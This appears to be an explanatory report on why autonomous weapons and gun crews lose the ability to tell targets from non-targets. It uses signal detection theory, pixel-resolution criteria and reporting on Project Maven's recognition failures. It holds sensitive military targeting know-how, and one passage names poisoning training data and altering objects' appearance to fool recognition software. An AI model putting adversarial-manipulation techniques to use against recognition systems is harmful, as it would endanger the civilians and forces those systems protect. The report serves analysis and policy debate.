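# How autonomous weapons lose the ability to tell targets from non-targets under attrition and time pressure

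## What it means for a weapon to tell targets from non-targets

An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Such weapons are older than modern artificial intelligence. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on US Navy ships for shooting down incoming missiles, entered service in 1980 and can run an entire engagement without input from the crew. Many land mines also fit the definition, since a footstep or a wheel sets them off without anyone choosing the target. Newer weapons carry software for recognising particular kinds of object, such as tanks or radar vehicles, and militaries are investing in versions for places where many other things are moving.

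Target discrimination is the technical task of telling lawful or intended targets from everything else a sensor detects, which may include civilians, friendly troops, tractors, livestock or a sun-warmed rock. Autonomous weapons face this task, and so do gun crews that work from a computer's recommendations. It gets harder in a long fight because attrition, the steady loss of soldiers, weapons, sensors and ammunition, leaves fewer means to see and shoot. An approaching missile may also leave only seconds to judge. The worry is that a weapon or crew under these conditions will end up attacking everything it encounters.

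### How much the human does

The US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) treats this as the standard view, shared by many other states, scholars and campaign groups. The American definition explicitly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. If a weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, the Department instead calls it semi-autonomous. A missile that a pilot has locked on to a particular ship is semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself there.

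People in the field often describe human control of a weapon by the person's position relative to a "loop". With a human in the loop, a person approves each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody is watching, or nobody could intervene in time. In practice, the line between having a veto and having no control is blurry, because a veto becomes less useful as the person has less time and information to decide.

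*Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives the example of a computer vision system that draws a human operator's attention to notable objects but cannot act on them. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) distinguishes such decision-support tools from autonomous weapons because they inform a decision to use force but do not apply that force. This distinction is sensible in law but matters less for target discrimination, because a school bus can still be destroyed if the software marks it as a missile launcher and a tired officer approves the strike.

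Definitions also matter politically. Lundgren and Wood note that in 2017 Britain's defence ministry reserved the term autonomous for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and could then state that it had no fully autonomous weapons. At the United Nations, a Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The report's definition largely follows the American one, but covers only weapons that can engage a target in a way that causes loss of life. Lundgren and Wood object that this still covers weapons built only to destroy equipment, because falling debris can kill people. States have not turned the definition into binding rules. In November they agreed to more talks but made no firm commitment, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots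 agree to more talks* (2026).

In a session of those talks that the United Nations transcribed, the chair explained that a weapon still counts as autonomous when its operators give it only a category of targets and the system determines which objects in that category to engage. For example, the operators might specify a type of tank, and the system would determine whether the object in front of it is one.

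### One engagement, step by step

One example of an autonomous weapon is a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Before launch, its operators load a target profile, a general description of what it should attack. In this example, the profile describes the shape and heat pattern of one type of enemy tank. The operators also set the area and time window in which the weapon may operate.

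The munition first has to *detect* something. Its infrared camera registers a warm object on a track beside a wood, which at this stage is only a patch of pixels that stands out from the background. The software then has to *classify* the patch. It compares the patch with the target profile and scores how well they match, say 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Next, the software *decides* by comparing the score with a threshold, the amount of evidence required to declare something a target. With a threshold of 0.80, the system declares the object a target, but with a threshold of 0.90, the munition flies on. Once the system has declared a target, the munition *attacks* by diving. A gun such as the Phalanx adds a kill assessment, which checks whether the shots destroyed the missile.

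The score depends on the sensor, the weather, the viewing angle and the examples the software learned from. People set the threshold according to how much risk of error they will accept, and they can change it without changing the sensor or the recognition software. A new threshold can change whether the weapon attacks an object, even if the object's score stays the same.

Engineers say that a weapon "decides", but this use of the word is contested. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, holds that the decision to attack always belongs to the person who launches the weapon. In Sari's account of military doctrine, much of the selection also happens well before launch, as staff officers narrow a pool of candidate targets in stages. Sari expects that for the foreseeable future autonomous weapons will do only some of the later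 steps, such as matching an object against a preset profile.

An autonomous weapon can attack the wrong target for several reasons. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) lists the target profile, the accuracy of the sensor, the reliability of the software or other technology that triggers the strike, and the accuracy of the strike itself. A careless profile alone can cause a wrong attack. If the operators describe their target as "any large vehicle on this road", the weapon could hit an ambulance even if its sensors and software work perfectly.

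### Four possible outcomes

Each decision has four possible outcomes, because an object either is or is not a target and the system either does or does not declare it one.

| | System declares a target | System does not declare a target |
|---|---|---|
| **The object is a target** | **Hit.** A ship's defensive gun picks out an incoming missile. | **Miss.** A drone passes over an enemy tank under camouflage netting. |
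| **The object is not a target** | **False alarm.** A munition seeking army trucks picks out a similar truck full of fleeing civilians. | **Correct rejection.** A weapon that hunts submarines ignores a merchant ship. |

A "hit" is a correct declaration that an object is a target, so a munition that recognises a tank and then misses it has still scored a hit. A false alarm does no damage until a person or system acts on it. If the weapon strikes the object it wrongly declared a target, the result is a false target attack.

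Two rates summarise how a system performs. The hit rate is the share of real targets that it declares to be targets, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it declares to be targets. Neither rate means much alone. If a munition with a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent flies over 10 tanks and 200 civilian vehicles, it will declare 9 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles to be targets. More than half of its declared targets will be civilian, which the hit rate alone does not show.

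When a weapon's hit rate equals its false alarm rate, whatever the level, its declaration that an object is a target gives no information about whether it really is one. Both rates are 100 per cent for a weapon that attacks everything and zero for a weapon that never fires.

The table does not show whether a right answer had good grounds. In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), the philosopher S. Kate Devitt describes a soldier who concludes that a person is a civilian after seeing the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières help them. The person is a civilian, but the soldier is right only by luck, because the charity also treats fighters. A weapon that attacks everything is also right only by luck when it hits a target, yet it would look excellent in a short trial on ground that held only enemy vehicles.

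### Tanks and people

The law of war requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. They may direct attacks only against combatants, military objectives, and civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities at the time.

This rule, called distinction, requires more than target discrimination does. A weapon can strike an object that perfectly matches its target profile but is protected by law. The likelihood of this depends heavily on the kind of target. Lawyers call a tank a military objective "by nature" because it contributes to the enemy's fighting simply by being what it is, and it will probably still be a military objective an hour after launch. It also has a distinctive shape and heat pattern, so identifying one is mostly a matter of recognising its appearance, though this is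 hard in smoke or under netting. The weapon must also establish which side the tank belongs to, and a picture of the hull may not show this, since Russia and Ukraine both field the T-72.

Trucks are harder to classify because a civilian truck that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers is a military objective only while the army uses it that way. The same truck looks no different from above when it is carrying a family.

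A person's appearance may reveal almost nothing about whether they are a lawful target. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who wants money remains protected from attack, but one who aims to help the enemy is taking a direct part in hostilities and becomes a lawful target for as long as that participation lasts. A camera cannot detect this difference in motive. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may produce much the same sensor readings as one who is about to shoulder it. A white flag is ambiguous because some states read it as surrender and others as a request to talk. A wounded soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds. The law also requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in cases of doubt, and a target profile has to account for that.

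Devitt retells a case from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018). A young girl herding goats in Afghanistan circled Scharre's sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not shoot her. A weapon programmed to attack anyone who met the legal test for a target might have shot her, perhaps lawfully.

The ICRC concludes that a generalised profile is unlikely to capture the signals that show a person to be protected, and it wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people. It concedes that these judgements are already difficult for humans. Devitt, by contrast, suggests that software may eventually work through many aspects of distinction faster and more thoroughly than a person could. For now, by the ICRC's account, militaries typically use autonomous weapons only against things like missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians,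 and almost always with an operator watching who can step in. Those settings already exclude many non-targets, so a good record there is weak evidence of how the same technology would perform on a crowded road.

### Three routes to attacking everything

In this report, "collapse" means that a weapon or crew treats nearly every object it encounters as an enemy, whatever the evidence. Three processes can cause it, and they may look identical from the ground.

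Smoke, jamming, damaged sensors or unfamiliar terrain can degrade the system's evidence until targets and non-targets, such as tanks and tractors, receive similar scores. The hit rate and the false alarm rate then move closer together. Devitt imagines a drone that normally identifies targets using its own image recognition, a human operator and confirmation from other intelligence. If the enemy cuts its communications, only the on-board camera and software remain, and Devitt suggests that the drone may then have to withdraw because it no longer has sufficient grounds to attack. When a weapon cannot separate targets from non-targets, its threshold determines whether it attacks most of what it meets or hardly any of it, so poor evidence does not by itself cause indiscriminate fire.

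**The threshold drops.** The sensors may work as well as ever, but the weapon accepts a lower score before classifying an object as a target. A commander who expects to be overrun might lower the threshold from 0.8 to 0.4, and a program might do the same as a munition's battery runs down. More real targets then qualify, but so do more non-targets, such as tractors. The system still has the information to tell them apart, so raising the threshold again would restore discrimination.

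**Classification disappears** when someone decides that anything in a certain area counts as a target. The system or crew then only has to detect an object and check its position. Investigators and journalists have alleged that this happened in some drone attacks in Ukraine. It can happen even when the operator's picture is sharp, because nobody is using the picture to identify the object. A pressure mine works in nearly the same way, since its only test is a minimum weight. Such a rule can be harmless in a stretch of sea that contains only incoming missiles, but only as long as nobody enters it.

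A threshold of zero and an area rule lead to the same behaviour, so the distinction between them is partly one of convenience. It is still useful because the remedies differ. A better camera helps when the evidence is poor, but not when the order is to attack whatever moves. A stricter threshold corrects one that has been relaxed, but if tanks and tractors receive the same scores, it can only reduce the number of attacks on both. Attrition can also cause all three problems at once. A unit that has lost its reconnaissance drones sees less, may become more willing to shoot at what it does see, and may find it simpler to declare the whole valley hostile.

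A weapon can also fail by not firing. If the threshold is too high for the evidence available, the system holds fire on everything it meets, including real targets. With a loitering munition over a road, this may waste one munition, but a ship may be lost if its last-defence gun doesn't fire at an incoming missile. The people who set the threshold on such a gun therefore have a strong reason to accept more false alarms.

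## Why weaker evidence can end in firing at everything, or at nothing

A ship's crew can miss fewer missiles by accepting more false alarms, but as the evidence gets weaker, the crew must accept more false alarms to keep misses equally rare. Signal detection theory describes this tradeoff mathematically. Engineers developed it in the 1950s for electronic signals, and psychologists and doctors later adopted it. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) applies it to yes-or-no questions such as whether a patient has cancer, whether a suitcase contains explosives, and whether an approaching plane is going to attack a ship.

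### Two overlapping curves

Suppose a sensor scores thousands of tractors by how much each one resembles a tank. The scores vary with the light, the angle and the tractor. On a graph they form a bell curve, with most scores near the average. The scores for thousands of tanks form another bell curve with a higher average. Where the curves overlap, the same score can come from either kind of vehicle, so any rule that relies on the score will misclassify some vehicles.

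Sensitivity, or d' ("d-prime"), measures how far apart the curves are. It is the gap between their averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of width that the basic model assumes is the same for both curves. With a threshold halfway between the averages, a system with a d' of 3 classifies about 93 per cent of objects correctly. This falls to 69 per cent at a d' of 1 and 60 per cent at 0.5. When d' is zero, the curves coincide and the score cannot help distinguish targets from non-targets.

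In this model, the hit rate and the false alarm rate are enough to calculate d'. In an example from Landy's *Signal Detection Theory*, an observer says "yes" on 47 of 60 trials with a signal (78 per cent) and on 21 of 60 trials without one (35 per cent), which gives a d' of about 1.17. *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (Deza, Surana and Eckstein, 2019) used the same measure for 120 people who searched pictures for armed individuals among unarmed ones. When the searchers could see a neural network's suggestions, they made fewer false alarms on average, but their d' did not change significantly, because the better searchers had become stricter about what they reported.

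Weiner and Rocklin (1994), in *Discrimination Performance Requirements for Ballistic Missile Defense*, apply the theory to how a defence might tell nuclear warheads from decoys. They call d' the "k factor". A crude sensor lowers it by adding measurement error, which widens both curves, while a good decoy lowers it by bringing the averages closer together. Warheads and decoys each vary among themselves, so even a perfect sensor leaves some overlap, and improvements to the sensor bring diminishing returns.

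### The trade between hits and false alarms

Swets and colleagues use breast cancer screening to show the effect of lowering a threshold. A radiologist who orders more tests whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5 per cent might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. If the same radiologist, reading the images equally well, lowers the threshold to 2 per cent, he or she might catch 95 of the cancers and alarm 50 of the healthy women.

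A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. It runs from the bottom left, where the system never declares a target, to the top right, where it declares everything a target. When d' is high, the curve bulges towards the top left corner, where the system hits every target and raises no false alarms. As d' falls, the curve flattens towards the diagonal, where the two rates are equal.

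A system's sensitivity determines its ROC curve, and its threshold determines where on that curve it operates. Every ROC curve passes through the top right corner, where the system fires at everything, so a weapon with excellent sensors can end up there as easily as one with ruined sensors.

### The best threshold

The best threshold is the one with the lowest average cost over many decisions. To state it, set the average score of non-targets at zero and measure scores in standard deviations. If the curves have equal widths, the best threshold is then:

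threshold = d'/2 + ln(B)/d'

The first term, d'/2, is the midpoint between the two averages. The second moves the threshold away from the midpoint by an amount that depends on B:

B = (odds of non-target to target) × (cost of a wrong attack ÷ cost of a miss)

The cost of a wrong attack is how much worse it is to attack a non-target than to leave it alone, and the cost of a miss is how much worse it is to leave a target alone than to attack it. The natural logarithm of B, ln B, is negative when B is below 1 and positive when it is above 1. Common targets and a high cost of a miss therefore lower the threshold, while rare targets and a high cost of a wrong attack raise it.

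Landy derives the formula from the expected value of each choice. Attacking is worthwhile when the probability that the object is a target, times the loss from a miss, exceeds the probability that it is not, times the loss from a wrong attack. By Bayes' rule, this holds when a target is more than B times as likely as a non-target to produce the observed score. For two bell curves of equal width, the natural logarithm of this likelihood ratio is d' times the score, minus half of d' squared. Setting this equal to ln(B) and solving for the score gives the threshold.

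The same rule has a simpler form for a system that outputs probabilities. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), which covers cyberattack alerts, sets the threshold at the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss. If a munition's score were a true probability, a threshold of 0.80 would mean that its operators considered a wrong attack four times as bad as a miss, and a threshold of 0.90 would mean nine times as bad. A commander who cut the threshold to 0.40 would be treating a miss as one and a half times as bad as a wrong attack, whether or not the commander thought of it that way.

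### The same loss of evidence, opposite results

The formula divides ln(B) by d', so the same B moves the threshold farther from the midpoint as the evidence gets worse. The shift is six times as large at a d' of 0.5 as at a d' of 3.

This example uses invented numbers. A gun defends a base, and a loitering munition watches a road. In both places 60 per cent of contacts are hostile, so the odds of non-target to target are 40 to 60, or two thirds. At the base, a miss is twice as bad as a wrong attack, so B is one third. On the road, a wrong attack is five times as bad as a miss, so B is about 3.3. Each weapon uses the best threshold for its situation, and both lose the same amount of sensitivity.

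| Sensitivity (d') | Base gun: threshold | Base gun: hit rate | Base gun: false alarm rate | Road munition: threshold | Road munition: hit rate | Road munition: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.13 | 97% | 13% | 1.90 | 86% | 3% |
| 1 | −0.60 | 95% | 73% | 1.70 | 24% | 4% |
| 0.5 | −1.95 | 99% | 97% | 2.66 | 1.5% | 0.4% |

As the evidence weakens, the base gun ends up firing at nearly everything and the road munition at nearly nothing. The munition's false alarm rate first rises slightly, peaking at about 6 per cent when d' is roughly 1.6, then falls towards zero.

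Under the probability form of the rule, the gun should fire whenever the probability that an object is a target exceeds 33 per cent, while the munition should attack only above 83 per cent. Before either weapon looks at an object, that probability is 60 per cent. Good evidence moves it close to 100 per cent for a tank or close to zero for a tractor. Poor evidence barely moves it, so it usually stays between the two thresholds, and the gun fires at almost everything while the munition attacks almost nothing. At a d' of 0.5, fewer than 3 per cent of non-targets produce a score low enough to make the gun hold fire.

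The gun's hit rate is slightly higher with the worst sensor than with the best one, so hit rate alone is a misleading measure of performance. Compared with firing at everything, the best rule cuts the average penalty for the gun's errors by more than three quarters at a d' of 3, but by less than half of one per cent at 0.5. At 0.5, the sensor hardly affects what the gun does, and the decision depends almost entirely on the prior belief and the penalties assigned to errors.

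As evidence worsens, the best rule is eventually to fire at everything if B is below 1, and at nothing if B is above 1. With 60 per cent of contacts hostile, B is below 1 when a wrong attack is less than one and a half times as bad as a miss, and above 1 when it is more. If B is close to 1, the evidence has to become extremely poor before the best rule reaches either extreme.

Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, compare this to crossing a cluttered room in the dark. The obstacles are no more numerous or painful than in daylight, but a sensible person slows down and treats more shadows as obstacles. They also looked for the pattern in an experiment where people earned points for judging whether faces were angry. Among 67 people for whom misses were heavily penalised, those who were worse at telling the faces apart leaned further towards "angry". Among 75 people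 who saw few angry faces, the less sensitive ones leaned further towards "not angry". Both correlations were in the direction the theory predicts, but they were modest, at 0.26 and 0.48 in size, and they compare different people rather than the same people as their evidence worsens. People closer to the best threshold for their own sensitivity also earned more points.

A defence that insists on a fixed hit rate can also drift towards firing at everything, even if it never weighs the consequences of firing or holding fire. Weiner and Rocklin model an attack with one warhead and ten decoys, in which the defence must catch the warhead 90 per cent of the time. When the k factor is 3, it fires at about 1.3 objects on average. When discrimination weakens to a k factor of 1, it fires at about 7 of the 11. With no ability to discriminate, it has to fire at 9.9 of them.

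### What fear and expectation do to B

A unit that has taken losses may come to believe that most contacts are hostile, and may also fear a miss more than before. Either change lowers B, and the effect is much larger when the evidence is poor.

If the road munition's operators come to believe that 90 per cent of contacts are hostile instead of 60 per cent, but still consider a wrong attack five times as bad as a miss, B falls from 3.3 to about 0.56, crossing the dividing line. With a d' of 3, the best rule's false alarm rate rises from 3 to 10 per cent. With a d' of 1 it rises from 4 to 53 per cent, and with a d' of 0.5 from 0.4 to 82 per cent.

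Suppose they keep their original estimate of 60 per cent, but after an ambush they consider a miss as bad as a wrong attack. B falls to two thirds, and at a d' of 1 the false alarm rate rises from 4 to 46 per cent. If their estimate changes too, the rate reaches about 96 per cent. Running short of time or ammunition can also change how bad they consider a miss.

If nine in ten contacts really are hostile, lowering the threshold is correct under the formula. But a frightened crew may have little evidence for its estimate of how many contacts are hostile. If the crew assumes that every vehicle it destroys was an enemy, its own false alarms may even lead it to raise that estimate and lower the threshold again.

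Greitzer and Andrews (2009), in *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification*, argue that soldiers need training to counter the false expectations that can lead them to fire on their own side under anxiety and the stress of continuous operations. The paper proposes research on training, so it does not measure how far fear moves a soldier's threshold for firing.

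Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, measured thresholds for shooting. Thirty people played an infantry soldier in a modified video game and tried to shoot only enemies, whom they could recognise by uniform, rifle and movement. In most rounds, two of the ten friends or two of the ten enemies had a feature that normally belonged to the other side, such as the wrong uniform. The players' sensitivity did not change significantly, but their thresholds did. They became slightly readier to shoot when enemies looked ambiguous and much more reluctant when friends did.

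This is some evidence that uncertainty about who is who can make people more careful, at least when it reminds them that they might shoot a friend. But no player risked dying from a miss, so the experiment can't show whether people would be as careful in an ambush.

### One target in fifty

In the examples so far, most contacts have been hostile, but on many roads very few are. Suppose that one object in every 50 is a target, and that a weapon has a hit rate of 95 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. Out of 1,000 objects, it correctly identifies 19 of the 20 targets but also mistakes 49 of the 980 non-targets for targets, so only about 28 per cent of the objects it declares to be targets are real ones.

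The weapon's sensitivity is excellent, with a d' of about 3.3. In a trial with equal numbers of targets and non-targets, 95 per cent of its declared targets would be real. The fall to 28 per cent comes entirely from the lower base rate, the share of objects that are targets.

The problem is that a weapon with these two rates has its threshold at the midpoint, which is best only when B is 1. With 49 non-targets for every target, B is 1 only if a miss is 49 times as bad as a wrong attack. The crew of a ship under missile attack might accept that ratio, but it is hard to defend for a munition looking for one truck among civilian traffic. If the two errors are equally bad, B is 49 and the best threshold is much higher. At that threshold, the weapon declares about 14 of the 20 targets and 2 of the 980 non-targets to be targets. It misses more targets, but about 85 per cent of those it declares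 are real.

A mistaken belief about the base rate can undo this. Suppose the base gun, whose sensitivity has fallen to 1, moves to this road while its operators still assume that 60 per cent of contacts are hostile. Its false alarm rate of 73 per cent now applies to 980 non-targets, so it fires at about 711 of them to hit 19 targets. The threshold would have been the best available if the operators' assumption had been true.

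The enemy can also change the base rate deliberately. Weiner and Rocklin treat missile defence as a game in which the attacker decides how many warheads to replace with decoys. Light decoys are easier to recognise, but a missile can carry many more of them. Because the attacker chooses the mixture, past attacks are an unreliable guide to the odds in the next one, and the defender has to prepare for the worst mixture.

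### Costs and curves that nobody knows

The formula is only as accurate as its inputs, and no sensor can measure the costs. *Removable Defects* (2026), which covers when an automated system should act and when it should escalate a problem, calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". It argues that a detector should raise the alarm on weaker evidence as the stakes rise, and that a system that does not allow this adjustment is badly built.

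That advice suits an alarm that only prompts someone to take a closer look. Landy notes that a false alarm by an airport baggage screener leads to a search and an annoyed passenger. The paper on cyberattack alerts likewise recommends passing very uncertain cases to an analyst, even if they fall slightly below the threshold. Under the same policy, a weapon without human review would fire at some objects because their classification was uncertain.

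Setting the costs is therefore a moral judgement, and people with the same data can disagree about it. An officer responsible for the base and a family living beside the road would probably choose different values of B. Even agreement on the costs would not be enough to set the threshold. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) use signal detection theory to examine how values should affect standards of evidence in science, and conclude that setting the threshold properly also requires base-rate information.

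Designers can avoid assigning a weight to each error by using a Neyman-Pearson test, one of the methods in Kallas (2025), *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*. They still have to choose the highest false alarm rate they will accept, and the test then maximises the hit rate within that limit. With a limit of 5 per cent, the hit rate falls from 91 per cent at a d' of 3 to 26 per cent at 1 and 13 per cent at 0.5. The limit prevents indiscriminate fire as long as the system's estimate of its false alarm rate is right.

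The curves are also uncertain. Weiner and Rocklin explain that radar engineers understand random electronic noise well enough to achieve false alarm rates of one in 100 million. Weiner and Rocklin don't expect similar rates for decoys, because the link between an object's physical nature and its sensor readings is less well understood and the enemy is trying to make decoys and targets look alike. A mixture of decoy types can give the non-target curve several peaks. The curves may also differ in width. If target scores vary more than non-target scores, an unusually low score can also be a sign of a target, and the best rule needs two thresholds instead of one.

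People don't follow the formula exactly even when they know all the inputs. According to Landy, experiments typically find that people move their threshold in the right direction but not far enough. Lynn and Barrett add that people adjust more easily to how common targets are than to the consequences of errors. Human crews might therefore reach either extreme more slowly than the worked example suggests, although those experiments did not test people under fire.

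A machine with a fixed threshold doesn't adjust to weaker evidence. Suppose the base gun keeps the threshold of 1.13 that suited a d' of 3 after damage reduces its d' to 1. If that loss of sensitivity comes from real targets looking less like targets, the hit rate falls from 97 to 45 per cent and the false alarm rate stays at 13 per cent. If it comes from non-targets looking more like targets, the hit rate stays at 97 per cent and the false alarm rate rises from 13 to 81 per cent.

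## How sensors and recognition software lose accuracy in combat

The base gun lost sensitivity because of damage, but a fully working weapon can lose it too. Distance, smoke and snow remove detail from an image. Recognition software can also misread a sharp image if it shows something that was missing from the software's training examples.

### How many pixels a tank needs

Each pixel in a digital camera's image covers a wider patch of ground as the camera moves farther away, so a tank that spans a hundred pixels at close range may span only three from high altitude.

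In the 1950s, John Johnson, who worked on night vision for the US Army, measured how much detail people need to make out military objects. The resulting Johnson criteria separate three tasks. Detection means knowing that something is there, recognition means knowing that it is a tank rather than a truck, and identification means knowing which type of tank it is.

Jansen, Humphrey and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, use the criteria to plan drone patrols over a shipping facility. They measure detail as the number of pairs of pixel lines that fit across the object's narrower side, and call this number n. The number of pairs that gives a viewer a 50 per cent chance of success is n50. The chance of success for any other n is then:

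p = (n/n50)^x ÷ (1 + (n/n50)^x), where x = 2.7 + 0.7 × (n/n50)

n50 is 1 for detection, and the classic figures are about 4 for recognition and 6.4 for identification. Suppose a drone 1 kilometre up looks straight down at a tank 3.6 metres wide, and each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground.

| Height | Pixels across the tank | Chance of detecting it | Chance of recognising it | Chance of identifying it |
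|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 12 | over 99% | 82% | 45% |
| 2 km | 6 | 99% | 28% | 9% |
| 4 km | 3 | 82% | 5% | 2% |

At 4 kilometres, a viewer will usually notice the tank but almost never recognise it as one. People are even harder to make out. Someone half a metre wide spans fewer than two pixels even at 1 kilometre, where the formula gives about a one in three chance of detecting them. A rifle in that person's hands would be far narrower than a pixel.

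The formula describes a human viewer with enough time to study the image, so it is only a rough guide to what software can do. It also does not give the chance of a false alarm, such as mistaking a tractor for a tank.

A drone that flies lower captures more detail, but Jansen and colleagues point out that its camera then covers a narrower strip, so it needs more passes to search the same area. A loitering munition with an hour of battery left may not have time for the extra passes, and flying lower also brings it closer to enemy guns.

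### Smoke, snow and wreckage

A camera can detect an object only if the object stands out from its surroundings. A daylight camera records reflected light, so it fails in darkness and smoke. A thermal camera records heat, so it works at night and through thin smoke, but thick fog absorbs infrared and some military smoke is designed to block it. Around dawn and dusk, a parked vehicle can reach the same temperature as the ground and fade from the thermal image. A running engine stands out well, but its heat alone doesn't show whether the vehicle is military or a civilian tractor.

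Partial cover reduces the number of pixels the target fills in the image. If a wall hides half the width of the tank listed in the table, the visible part is as many pixels wide as the whole tank would be from twice the height. Snow and netting blur the target's outline, which moves its score closer to those of the background. Decoys are non-targets that score close to real targets, as in the missile defence problem that Weiner and Rocklin analysed.

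Damage also changes what a target looks like. Much of the public evidence on this comes from Project Maven, a US military programme that began in 2017 as an effort to use AI to find objects in drone video. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote a 2026 book about the programme, told The Wire China that Maven's software could not pick out tanks with their turrets blown off when the United States first used it in Ukraine. It therefore could not help assess which tanks earlier strikes had destroyed.

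This problem grows as a battle goes on, because every destroyed tank leaves a wreck that is no longer worth attacking but still looks a lot like a target. Attacking a wreck may hurt nobody, but it uses up a munition that the unit might not be able to replace.

Manson reports that a drop of sea spray on the lens of a drone boat could make the software lose track of a ship. Having several lenses reduces this risk, but the protection weakens as the boat loses them.

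### Small computers

Maven's software can run on distant servers, but a munition that has to keep working when the enemy jams its radio link must carry its own computer. Weight, heat and battery power limit how much that computer can do.

A camera that records 30 frames a second at 3,840 by 2,160 pixels produces about 250 million pixels every second. To handle this much data, engineers often shrink each frame before the software analyses it, which discards detail the camera captured. If they shrink the frame to 640 pixels wide, the tank that spanned 12 pixels now spans 2, and a human viewer's chance of recognising it, by the Johnson formula, falls from 82 per cent to about 2 per cent. Engineers can instead cut the full frame into more than 20 tiles and analyse each one, but a slow processor might then get through only a frame or two each second while the vehicle below keeps moving.

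Software that examines each frame separately can also find an object in one frame and miss it in the next. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that this made Maven's first detections in Somalia flicker on and off. The software also marked far too many things. The analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the software.

Averaging the scores over many frames reduces flicker but helps less against a consistent mistake. Thirty frames of the same tractor, from the same angle and in the same light, provide little more evidence than one. If the software mistakes the tractor for a tank in the first frame, it will probably do the same in the rest.

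Evidence conflicts on how well target recognition works on board American drones. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that Maven's algorithms are now inside weapons as well as on servers. But in the conversation published as *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the drones she investigated. The software could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, and officials showed this to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 2025. However, it was difficult to fit to many different makes of drone, and some manufacturers preferred their own software.

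### Trained in the desert, used in the snow

Recognition software learns from images that people have labelled, adjusting many internal values until its labels match theirs. It can learn any pattern that improves the match, including patterns that have nothing to do with the object. If nearly everyone in the training footage is walking on dusty yellow ground, the software may rely partly on the ground when it labels something a person.

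Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can come from new terrain, a new season, a different camera angle or a new kind of vehicle. Ordinary testing may not reveal the problem, because developers often test the software on images held back from the training collection, and software that relies on a background feature common to those images, such as yellow ground, will pass easily.

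Maven's early training footage came mostly from the Middle East. According to *Point, click, destroy*, the models' success rates fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle. Manson told The Wire China that in Ukraine in 2022, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent and the software could not recognise objects in snow.

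The Maven team responded by collecting new satellite images, including pictures of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv. Bateman and Manson describe companies retraining the algorithms overnight. The scores began to recover, although Manson does not say how far. This is good evidence that new data can restore much of the lost accuracy. It also means the software was at its worst in the opening days of the invasion, when a warning about approaching tanks was most valuable.

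Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group, contrasts learned recognition software with older air defence systems such as Aegis, which follow rules that programmers wrote out in full. Those older systems have also caused terrible accidents, but engineers could trace the rule responsible afterwards. The group argues that designers can't reliably predict how learned software will degrade in conditions its training data didn't cover, and that operators may get no warning when it does.

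A long war produces distribution shift even if the front line never moves. In Ukraine, crews have welded cages and metal sheds onto their tanks to protect them from drones, which greatly changes the tanks' outline. Attrition can also change which vehicles an army uses. An army that has lost many of its armoured carriers may move its soldiers in vans, cars and motorcycles, as Russian units have done. Retraining can teach software to recognise a tank under a metal shed, because a tank is still underneath, but teaching it that vans are targets makes every civilian van a possible false alarm.

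An opponent can also create the shift deliberately. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes two broad methods: corrupting the data a model learns from, and changing the appearance of objects so that a trained model mislabels them. The group argues that this is a reason to keep people involved, since a person may recognize a trick that fools the software. That holds for tricks aimed at the software, but a good inflatable tank can also fool people.

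### High confidence in wrong answers

The software's confidence scores often stay high when its accuracy falls, which makes the loss of accuracy more dangerous. If the scores fell too, a munition with a threshold of 0.80 would stop attacking when it flew into unfamiliar terrain.

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described how an experimental target recogniser lost accuracy. According to his account, quoted in Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding*, the developers first gave the software data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The software was right about 25 per cent of the time. Simpson was more troubled that it estimated its own accuracy at 90 per cent, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI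 Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

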